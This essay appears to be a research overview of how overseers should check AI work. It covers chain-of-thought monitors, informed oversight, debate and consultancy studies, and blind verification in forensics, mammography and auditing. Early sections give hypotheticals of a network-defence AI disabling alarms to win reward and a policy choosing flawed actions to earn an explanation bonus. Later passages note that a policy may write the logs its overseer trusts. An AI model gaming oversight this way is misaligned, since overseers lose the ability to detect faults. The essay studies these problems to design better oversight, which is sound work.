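*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that reasoning is worth preserving only if it makes a monitor materially better than one that sees actions alone. A designer can measure this by running the same monitor on the same cases with and without the reasoning. She should record both scores as well as the difference, because the difference can shrink for opposite reasons. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of bad runs with the reasoning and 60% without it, and a year later the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5. If the scores are now 80% and 75%, the monitor has become better at catching bad runs from actions alone. If they are 65% and 60%, the reasoning has become less informative, and the overseer is catching fewer bad runs than before.

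### The policy's explanations as hints

An overseer can also ask the policy to explain its work. Researchers discussed this idea as *informed oversight*, the problem of giving an overseer access to all the policy's information about how good an action is. Suppose an AI system defends a computer network and is rewarded when its overseer sees no sign of an attack. It could get that reward by disabling the alarms. The overseer might watch every bit of data cross the network and still not understand what had happened.

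One proposed answer is to give a low score to any action the overseer doesn't understand. But some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a policy that can't use them will do worse than one that can. The overseer could approve such actions because similar ones have turned out well. She would then be judging by results again, and the policy might have information showing that a result only looks good.

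Another proposal has the policy supply an explanation with each action, which the overseer uses as a hint. One objection is that she sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and rewarding the policy for her approval does little to encourage such hints. The policy may also rely on patterns in its training data that are too complicated to explain in any hint.

Saunders writes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that Paul Christiano suggested rewarding the policy for the overseer's approval plus a measure of how informative the policy's explanation is. Saunders points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action.

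Suppose an action has a hidden flaw, and the overseer would give it 9 points if she didn't know about the flaw and 4 if she did. The policy gains by revealing the flaw only if the bonus for an informative explanation is more than 5 points. But if the bonus is 6, a flawed action whose flaw is revealed earns 10 points in total, while a sound action with little to explain earns 9. The policy would then do better by choosing flawed actions and revealing their flaws.

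A designer can instead reward a second model for finding faults in the first model's work. The reward gives the second model an incentive to supply the missing hints, but the overseer still has to check whether its objections are right.

The overseer can use the same incentives to judge how far to trust the policy's explanations. Admitting that it lost the solution *x* = 0 is likely to lower the policy's score, so she has good reason to follow up such an admission. A remark that step 3 is routine carries no such risk and deserves little weight. She could therefore record a verdict on the result or the actions first, then read the reasoning for signs of trouble. If the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for something that worried her, she should check that explanation before dropping the concern. When the explanation is true, this check will take time she could have saved.

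## Telling a human judge what the model answered

A person who checks an AI system's answer has usually read it before she starts. Most experiments with human judges use one of three set-ups, which differ in what the judge is told about the answer the model favours.

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. In *consultancy*, a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer the experimenters gave it, and the judge can ask it questions. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself.

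| Set-up | What the judge learns about the model's own choice | Score for always agreeing with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Nothing, if the designer hides it | Does not apply |
| Consultancy | Nothing, because chance decides the side | 50% |
| Open consultancy | The choice and the argument for it | The model's own accuracy |

A designer can also let the judge in a debate see the model's answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a proposed answer and then a critic's view of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares the judge in a consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Since the model normally picks that answer, most everyday checking resembles open consultancy.

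### Early debate experiments

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters were people, many of them from a university debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In about half of the consultancy errors, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge.

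*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. In a further test with AI judges, the judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

The consultants in both studies argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues wanted to model a worst case, in which developers train a system on the approval of people who can't tell true answers from false ones. But real systems are often right much more than half the time, so a judge who trusts them does better than these experiments suggest.

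In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the consultant choose its own answer and used AI models as judges. The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant chose the right answer or a wrong one. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges did slightly worse if that answer was right and much better if it was wrong.

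### Debates about real facts

Two newer studies used factual claims about the world, on which judges already have opinions, instead of hidden stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge recorded a first answer about a claim, questioned the AI debaters or consultant over three rounds, then answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

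In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain could come from people merely becoming less sure of a false belief. Its final accuracy comes from about 90 people and isn't clearly above chance. A majority vote among judges after the debate gave 62.5%, and letting people discuss the question as well did not raise accuracy further. AI judges showed no consistent gain from debate.

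In these studies, debate also had an advantage on questions that people could look up, but the consultants still argued for the wrong side half the time. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how much that matters.

| Judge's first answer | Side the consultant argued for | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
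| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

Suppose judges start out right 60% of the time and always react at these rates. With a consultant who is right half the time, they finish at about 60%, as they did in the experiment. With a consultant who is right 75% of the time, they finish at about 72%. The second result looks like a success, although the judges behaved the same way in both cases and would have scored 75% by accepting everything the consultant said.

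### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested people with a model of that accuracy. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and participants dealt with each one in three stages:

1. They set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was.
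2. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then set the slider again. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and set the slider a final time.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. For example, in one Lojban question, GPT-4 chose between two translations by claiming that the verb *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Its first two research questions were about the exact meaning of each verb.

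Participants with this guidance got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. Each participant did up to 16 hours of research, but on average they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, which would have scored 75%.

The guidance may even have done some harm. Participants who had it moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than those without it, but just as far towards its wrong ones. In the first wave of 67 people, the guided group scored slightly lower, at 72% against 74%. That gap disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who earned a bonus for correct answers and could stop researching once they had made up their minds. The guidance also wasn't very good. For the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards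 the truth.

Most worryingly, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, though, so the research or their own knowledge helped them somewhat to tell the two apart.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another couldn't follow the legal material and leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, a legal argument can cite a real rule but misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule will find that it exists, but that is little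 evidence that the conclusion follows.

### Questioning the model instead

Recchia and colleagues had let people talk to the model in a preliminary experiment, described in the extended version of the paper (2025). Each of 192 people answered four questions. GPT-3.5 had already answered three of them correctly and one incorrectly. Participants recorded a first answer, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, typically spending about seven minutes per question. They had no other sources.

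Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time. After the conversation, accuracy was 69%, or 73% for a group that had first read the model's arguments for both answers. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. Reading the arguments made no clear difference overall, but people who had read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. That last result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it resembles what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

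Participants found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from information in those replies, or did both. A model that consistently defended a wrong answer would have given them much less useful evidence.

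The preliminary experiment followed up a more hopeful result from Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight, in which people who chatted with an unreliable model scored higher than either the model or people working alone. The researchers suggested that strategies participants had reported, such as cross-examining the model, contributed to the higher scores. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the factual questions: people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

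Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, so she gets about 55 right. The model gets 65 right and does equally well on the questions she knows and those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 79 right without weighing any arguments. If a newer model gets 98 right, the same strategy gets her about 99, but she accepts every mistake the model makes on the questions she doesn't know.

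The transcripts fit this account. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. In a repeat of the study with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. There was no such pattern for questions about long stories, whose answers nobody could have known in advance. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use, so the message counts can't prove that participants were copying, but they weaken the claim that cross-examination produced the gains.

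### Was it confirmation bias?

Some of the extra confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers was reasonable. A person who has no idea about a question and learns that a model is right 75% of the time should become 75% confident in its answer. This includes the 12 questions it gets wrong, because she can't tell which they are. The rise between the first and second slider settings is therefore not evidence of bias.

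Participants became more confident in wrong answers after doing research, which is harder to defend. Suppose a search finds support for 80% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer should move up to 86% if she finds support and down to 50% if she doesn't. Her average confidence in the wrong answers would then fall to about 64%.

Confirmation bias would explain that, but so would two other things. Participants may have trusted the model too little when they first read its answer, then corrected for this later. Or the questions that GPT-4 got wrong may be ones where ordinary web pages lead most people to the wrong answer, whether or not they have seen the model's answer.

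A group that researched the questions without seeing the AI's answer could separate these explanations, but both groups in the randomised trial saw GPT-4's answer first. Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who searched the web without an AI answer, and they averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. So there is no sign that seeing the answer improved accuracy, but ten people are too few to say much, since their true average could easily lie anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 80s. They were also not randomly assigned to research without the answer.

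Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the trial, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 12 points, compared with 4 and 6 in the two main groups. We would expect this difference if people who saw GPT-4's answers mostly adopted them, because they would then score close to 75%. Seeing the answers may have raised the weakest researchers' scores and lowered those of the strongest.

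A proper blind group would need to be larger and randomly chosen, and its score on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong would matter most. If blind researchers got most of those right and researchers who saw GPT-4's answer didn't, seeing the answer would be to blame. If both groups made the same mistakes, the cause would be the questions or the available sources, and hiding the answer wouldn't help. The other 36 questions would show how much accuracy researchers lose by working blind, because they would miss some answers that the model could have given them. Revealing the model's answer at the end and asking for one more estimate would show whether people can use it well once they have evidence of their own.

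### Committing to a view first

An obvious remedy is a sequential check in which the judge records her own answer before she sees the model's, but this clearly wasn't enough in two studies that used it. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' trial recorded their own answer with the first slider. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study also answered first, and they still gave up half of their right answers when the consultant argued against them. Recording an answer may have helped somewhat, since neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step.

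*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Recording a person's first answer at least lets researchers measure both. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made each of 50 predictions twice, once before and once after seeing AI advice. The researchers counted how often participants switched to the AI's answer and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Without the first prediction, the researchers couldn't have distinguished people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it.

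A firmer first view protects a judge better, but it also has a drawback. Rahman and colleagues grouped judges by their confidence in their first answers.

| Confidence in first answer | Harmful flips, consultancy | Helpful flips, consultancy | Harmful flips, debate | Helpful flips, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 41% | 54% | 12% | 62% |
| 40% to 70% | 36% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| Above 70% | 27% | 42% | 13% | 33% |

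In consultancy, the most confident judges gave up fewer right answers, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones. Debate reduced switches from right answers to wrong ones at every level of confidence. Confident judges may have known more, so the table doesn't show what would happen if a designer made unsure judges commit more firmly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their first view. People who were already confident of the truth resisted false arguments better. But 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and in those cases a firm commitment would make the mistake harder to correct.

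In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who spent longer on a decision more often kept their own right answers when the advice was wrong, but they also rejected good advice more often. The researchers didn't control how long people took, so difficult cases may explain part of this. Participants with more at stake took longer but still tended to give in to wrong advice more often.

Withholding the advice entirely has a clearer benefit when the advice is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared decisions about tutoring that tutors and online participants made with and without AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no suggestion made its mistake less often than people who saw one, whether the suggestion was a bare label or came with reasoning or highlighted text. This comparison leaves out the questions where the AI was right and a suggestion could have helped.

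These results suggest that the judge should research the question before she sees the answer, not just record a guess. Participants in the 2026 trial hadn't looked anything up when they saw GPT-4's answer, so they had almost no reason to stick to their own guesses. Showing the answer at the end of the 20 minutes instead would take no extra time.

The judge spends the extra time afterwards, on the questions where she and the model disagree. Suppose she researches the 48 questions without seeing the model's answers and gets 73% right, the model gets 75% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 30 questions, and the shared answer will be right on 26 of those. If she spends another 20 minutes on each of the roughly 18 disagreements and settles three-quarters of them correctly, she finishes with about 40 right, or 84%. This takes about six hours on top of the original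 16. The gain will be smaller if she and the model tend to get the same questions wrong, which is likely, and it could vanish if she defends her first answer whatever she finds. When they disagree, she should therefore look for evidence that would decide between the two answers, and be as ready to drop her own as the model's.

Sometimes a designer can't hide the model's answer, because the judge can guess it. If she has to judge whether a model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' aims, she already knows what it claims. Recchia and colleagues call this *implicit consultancy* and warn that it could bias a judge before any method of oversight starts. Nobody has tested a remedy. It is reasonable to try giving her the best case for each answer before she starts, since that seemed to help in the preliminary experiment on the questions where the model was wrong.

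## Adding a second human check in forensics, medicine and auditing

Crime laboratories, screening clinics and audit firms had to decide what a checker should see long before there was AI work to check. In laboratories and clinics, one expert checks another's conclusion, while in an audit an outsider checks figures the client prepared. Most of the evidence from these fields comes from professionals doing their usual work, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants were mostly researching unfamiliar subjects.

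### Open and blind verification

A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, with a clearer print from a known person. She can conclude that both came from the same finger, rule that out, or call the comparison inconclusive. A second examiner may then verify her conclusion. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a statement of research needs from a US body that develops forensic standards, distinguishes two ways to do this. In *open verification*, the second examiner knows the first one's decision and may have access to the notes. In *blind verification*, the second examiner sees neither the decision nor the notes.

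Open verification failed badly in 2004, after bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators and shared it with the FBI. The FBI's database search listed Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as one of the closest candidates, and an examiner identified the print as his. A second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, agreed with it, as did a supervisor and later a court-appointed expert. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

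The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found that the two men's prints were unusually similar. But once the examiners had noticed the similarities, Mayfield's print contaminated their reading of the smudged print, and they began to see further features in it that were suggested by his print but weren't there.

The FBI reviewed two years of casework, according to the Office of Justice Programs, and an internal committee recommended research into how often examiners make mistakes. *The Scientific Process of Blind Verification* (Suchma, 2011) reports that the FBI and other laboratories also introduced blind verification for firearms and documents as well as fingerprints. Blind verification might not have prevented the Madrid error, because a second examiner would still have compared the smudged print with Mayfield's, which was similar in real ways, and could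 have misread it in the same way.

### Recording the evidence before the comparison

A different remedy changes the order in which each examiner sees information. Krane, Ford and colleagues proposed it in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008) for DNA samples that mix material from several people. The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample without seeing anyone's profile and writes down which genetic variants would include or exclude someone as a contributor. She then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim, and updates her record. Before she sees a suspect's profile, she calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population. A case manager who knows all the details of the case decides what to test and keeps the other details from her.

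Under this procedure, the analyst may change her first reading as much as she likes after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as she documents the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, adds limits. For a fingerprint, it would work like this:

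1. The examiner sees only the crime-scene print, marks its features, and decides whether it is clear enough to compare.
2. She rates her confidence in this analysis and saves the record.
3. She sees the known person's print for the first time and compares the two.
4. She may then revise her original marks, but only within limits set in advance, and she records every change.

Dror and colleagues suggest several possible limits. The laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also let them revise tentative marks fairly freely, but forbid any change to a confident mark or send it to another examiner for blind review. They don't want to ban all changes, because the second print can alert an examiner to something she overlooked.

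The choice of limit matters. In the Madrid case, the examiners went wrong by adding features, so a rule against deletions would not have prevented the error. A cap on changes might have, or a rule that sends features added late to someone who hasn't seen the suspect's print.

Critics of the 2008 proposal wrote letters arguing that the evidence for it was thin. Wells pointed out that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the remedy had worked. Krane and colleagues replied that people in general tend to see what they expect in ambiguous data, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts are immune. Ostrum reviewed the studies they had cited and found that several had tested only students. In two small studies of qualified fingerprint experts, misleading information mostly moved conclusions away from identification, the opposite of what happened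 in the Mayfield case.

Scientific American reports that some European laboratories use linear sequential unmasking, but that it is not yet established in the United States.

### What a second examiner catches

The research that followed the Madrid case included the first large test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. They chose difficult pairs. For the pairs from different people, they searched a database covering more than 58 million people for the closest lookalikes.

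Examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1%. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair, although an average of 23 judged each one. For five of the six pairs, a large majority correctly excluded a match. A second examiner working independently would therefore probably have caught these errors, but six errors are too few to show that a second examiner would almost never repeat one.

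Wrong exclusions were far more common. Examiners excluded 7.5% of matching pairs, and 85% of examiners did this at least once. Nearly all examiners who saw certain pairs made this mistake. For example, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded a match in which the known person's print was badly distorted.

Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of matching pairs when the total included pairs in which they found the crime-scene print too poor to use. If every matching pair were equally likely to be wrongly excluded, two examiners would both make that error in 0.3% of cases (5.3% × 5.3%). Ulery and colleagues estimate the real figure at 0.85%, about three times as high. So a second examiner would repeat about one wrong exclusion in six (0.85 ÷ 5.3) and disagree with the first examiner on the other five. Even if the second examiner only called the comparison inconclusive, the disagreement would give the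 laboratory a reason to look again.

These figures come from separate examinations of the same prints. The study had no group of examiners who saw an earlier conclusion, so it can't show how many of the errors open verification would also have caught. The participants also knew they were being tested.

Guidelines at the time required laboratories to verify identifications but not exclusions, so laboratories were checking the conclusion that examiners got wrong least often. This is reasonable because a false identification can send an innocent person to prison. But verifying only identifications weakens blind verification, because second examiners know what the first examiner decided without being told. Ulery and colleagues recommend also sending other conclusions to second examiners.

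Open verification, in which the second examiner knows the first's conclusion, seems to suppress much disagreement in firearms casework. In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 12.5% of conclusions under open verification, and in 42.3% when the second was blind to the first's conclusion. The final report was also more likely to adopt the conclusion of the examiner with higher status. Nobody knows the right answers in real cases, so some of the extra disagreements may have been the second examiner's mistakes. But a laboratory using open verification would never have discussed most of those disagreements.

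### What blind verification costs a laboratory

For six months, the US Army's crime laboratory had a second examiner blindly verify every fingerprint comparison in its live cases (Wortman, 2018, *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications*). The second examiner received only the two sets of prints. She didn't know the first examiner's marks or conclusion, whether the known print came from a database search, or whether it belonged to a victim or a suspect. She could ask what surface the crime-scene print came from, because the surface affects how a print looks. The examiners then compared conclusions and resolved any differences under the laboratory's usual rules.

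The laboratory recorded how often the examiners disagreed and how long verification took, but the published abstract gives neither figure. Another laboratory would need both to decide whether to adopt the procedure.

Seven years later, OSAC wrote that no complete, well-designed study comparing the costs and benefits of open and blind verification had been published. It called blind verification costly and said its effect on accuracy was unclear. OSAC's own standards documents recommend blind verification in several circumstances, but without supporting data. So more than twenty years after Madrid, the case for blind verification of fingerprints still depends on indirect evidence, such as the study by Ulery and colleagues.

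### Second readers of mammograms

Breast screening provides much better evidence, because programmes record millions of results and later learn which women had cancer. In many European countries, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some programmes let the second reader see the first one's decision.

Two large comparisons measured the effect of hiding the first reader's decision from the second. A Dutch programme alternated monthly between open and blind second reading, for about 87,000 screenings in total. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.1 million screenings from 43 English centres, some of which used blind reading and some open, and also summarised the Dutch results. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, while the English centres sent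 disagreements to a third reader or a group. Researchers later estimated what would have happened in the Dutch programme with a third reader.

| Programme | If the readers disagree | Women recalled, open | Women recalled, blind | Cancers caught, open | Cancers caught, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Recall | 2.9% | 3.3% | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Netherlands, estimated | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
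| England | Third reader or group decides | 4.2% | 4.0% | 82.6% | 82.4% |

In the last two columns, the cancers to be caught include those that appeared between screenings. With automatic recall, blind reading caught more cancers but caused more false alarms. With a third reader, blind reading slightly reduced recalls, and neither set of results shows a clear change in the share of cancers caught.

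The English data suggest why. If the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time when that decision was hidden and 33.0% when it was visible. If the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision barely changed how often the second reader disagreed. Second readers seem to have copied some recalls but hardly any clearances. A copied recall looks like agreement, so the third reader never sees the case and the woman comes back for tests she might not have needed.

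Cooper and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the English comparison. First readers also recalled fewer women where second readers were blind (5.1% compared with 5.4%), although a first reader has no earlier decision to copy. Centres that used blind reading may have had better readers. The result was similar in the six centres that used both methods, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Dutch comparison is more convincing on this point because the same programme switched back and forth between the two methods.

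Besides taking up the reader's time, blind reading can lead to more needle biopsies in women who turn out not to have cancer. In the Dutch programme, Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found about 2.4 more of these biopsies per 1,000 screenings under blind reading than under open reading (*Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*).

Second reading, blind or not, also takes a lot of work for each additional cancer it finds. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers examined 99,013 mammograms, recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Blind second readers examined the same mammograms and added 612 recalls and 82 cancers. That is about 1,200 extra readings and 7.5 extra recalls for each additional cancer, compared with 4.8 recalls per cancer for the first readers.

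Some screening programmes let the second reader choose whether to see the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied a Scottish service where second readers started blind but could look up that opinion. They agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, though the records didn't show who had looked. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it covered only 712 cancers and left out those that appeared between screenings, so it could easily have missed an effect. More agreement did save work, as a pair of readers with high agreement (a kappa of 0.8) would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the third reader than a pair with a kappa of 0.4.

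A randomised trial with skin biopsies shows more directly that an earlier opinion can change an expert's mind. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 specialists each diagnosed 18 biopsies, then diagnosed them again at least a year later. The second time, some cases came with another specialist's real diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than the participant's own first one. Compared with seeing no diagnosis, seeing a more severe one made participants 1.5 times as likely to increase the severity of their own, and seeing a less severe one made them 1.4 times as likely to reduce it. Some participants gave up correct diagnoses. The effect was similar among those who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so it is safer to hide a colleague's opinion from checkers than to ask them whether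 they can ignore it.

### Auditors and the client's figure

Financial auditors can rarely work blind, because the client's accounts are what they check, but they can decide what a figure should be before comparing it with the client's. The international auditing standard ISA 520 covers *analytical procedures*, in which an auditor sets an expected value for a recorded amount, decides how large a difference she will accept, and investigates anything larger. Suppose a client owns 100 flats that rent for $1,000 a month each and are occupied 95% of the time. The auditor expects rental income of about $1.14 million for the year. If the accounts show $1.25 million and her limit is $40,000, she must ask why and find evidence for the answer.

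Another standard, ISA 540, covers estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will never arrive. It gives the auditor three options, which she can combine:

- She can look at what happened after the year ended, such as which customers paid.
- She can test how management made its estimate, including the method, the assumptions and the data.
- She can develop her own figure or range and compare it with management's.

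Under AS 2501, the US standard for auditing estimates, auditors have much the same choice. They can test management's method, which is a sighted check, or develop their own figure, which can be a blind check if they do it before looking at management's figure.

Testing management's estimate and making an independent one can lead to different results. Say customers owe a company $10 million, and management expects to lose 2% of it, or $200,000. One auditor tests management's method and finds that the arithmetic is right and that 2% matches the losses of three years ago. Another auditor starts from the list of unpaid bills. She expects to lose 1% of the $8 million that isn't yet due, 10% of the $1.5 million that is up to 90 days late, and 40% of the $500,000 that is more than 90 days late, for a total of $430,000. The first auditor could have found the problem by asking whether customers now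 pay later than they used to, but nothing in management's calculation would have prompted that question.

Auditors are as open to anchoring as other people. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing* (1981), Joyce and Biddle asked some auditors whether senior managers committed significant fraud at more than 10 in every 1,000 companies, and others whether it was more than 200. The auditors' own estimates then averaged about 17 in the first group and 43 in the second. In *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments* (1982), Kinney and Uecker tested the client's own unaudited figure, the anchor that matters most in practice. Auditors who had seen this figure set the range they would accept without investigation closer to it.

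This affects the third option too. An auditor who has seen the $200,000 may soften her assumptions or widen her range until the client's figure falls inside it. ISA 540 allows a range to include only amounts the evidence supports, but it doesn't require her to settle the range before she sees management's estimate. She may also use management's own data or model, so even a separate estimate may not be fully independent.

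Auditors seem to prefer checking an estimate with management's work in view. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed experienced auditors and found that most chose to test management's process. They tended to verify its parts one by one without considering whether the whole estimate was reasonable. A grader makes a similar mistake by approving each line of a proof and missing the gap between them.

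Still, none of this shows that auditors should always start from scratch. Management usually knows its business better than the auditor does, so moving towards its figure will often make an estimate more accurate. The anchoring experiments show that auditors move towards management's figure, but not whether they move too far when the client is honest. If the client is hiding losses, any movement towards its figure helps to hide them.

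### Using a second checker on AI work

The mammogram results suggest that a designer should decide how to handle disagreements before deciding whether to hide the first verdict from the second checker. Suppose two checkers review 1,000 pieces of AI work, of which 100 are faulty. Each catches 80% of the faulty pieces and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, and their errors are unrelated. A second checker who can see the first verdict adopts it in half the cases where the two would have disagreed. An arbiter, if there is one, is right 90% of the time.

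| Rule for disagreements | Second checker | Faulty work caught, of 100 | Good work rejected, of 900 | Cases for the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Open | 88 | 131 | 0 |
| Reject | Blind | 96 | 171 | 0 |
| Arbiter decides | Open | 86 | 58 | 97 |
| Arbiter decides | Blind | 93 | 25 | 194 |

With automatic rejection, blinding catches more faults but also rejects more good work, as it did in the Dutch programme. With an arbiter, blinding catches more faults and rejects less good work, but it doubles the arbiter's workload. If the second checker copies only rejections, as the English readers mostly did, open checking with an arbiter catches about 94 faults but still rejects about 62 good pieces.

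In a laboratory or clinic, the main cost of a second check is the second expert's time. A second AI judge costs little to run, so the main cost is likely to be the person who settles the disagreements. If that person has time for only 97 cases, the designer can't just blind the second judge and leave the remaining disagreements unresolved.

The example also assumes that errors are unrelated, but in the fingerprint study they were related even between examiners from different organisations. Two copies of one AI model will probably share more errors than two people do, and blinding doesn't remove shared errors, so a different model or a person is a better choice for the second check.

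A designer should also hide why the second checker is looking at a case. If software calls a second judge only after the first has accepted the work, the second judge may work this out or learn it from its instructions. Sending it some rejected work through the same channel, with the same prompt, prevents this and also shows how often the first judge rejects good work.

Linear sequential unmasking is easier to enforce with software than in a laboratory. A program can withhold the AI system's answer until the checker has saved her own analysis and her confidence in it. It can keep that original analysis and, if she later changes a judgment she was confident in, send the change to someone else. It can also record whether she opened the first verdict; the Scottish system did not record this. In England, a reader who was supposed to be blind to her colleague's decision could still find it in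 the paper notes, just as an AI judge can come across an earlier verdict in a run's log.

Of the three fields, auditing is the closest to AI oversight in one respect. A client prepares its accounts knowing that an auditor will check them, and it supplies much of the evidence, whereas a fingerprint doesn't change because someone will examine it. An AI policy may likewise write the log, the summary and the tests that its overseer relies on. If the overseer works out an expected result from the policy's own log, she is relying on the party she is checking, like an auditor who builds her estimate on management's data. She should take her inputs from a source the policy can't write to, such as the original database or a server's records. Where the work allows it, she can also follow the first option in ISA 540 and compare the policy's claims with what happened later.

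## Training and testing an overseer for a given level of access

A program can control what an AI judge sees and when. Developers can also train the judge to use that access well, and designers can then test which kind of access works best for the task.

### Judges that plan before they score

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge called EvalPlanner to compare two answers by writing an evaluation plan, applying it to both answers, and then giving a verdict. A plan can contain criteria, tests or a full solution. In one plan, for a question about a triangle, the judge calculated that the missing angle was 76° before listing any criteria.

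Training needs pairs of answers in which one is clearly better. For general requests, a model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version, and that answer counted as the worse one. For maths questions, the worse answer was one with a wrong result. Training then went as follows:

1. The model read only the request and wrote five plans.
2. It read both answers and applied each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order.
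3. The researchers sorted these attempts by whether they ended in the right verdict.
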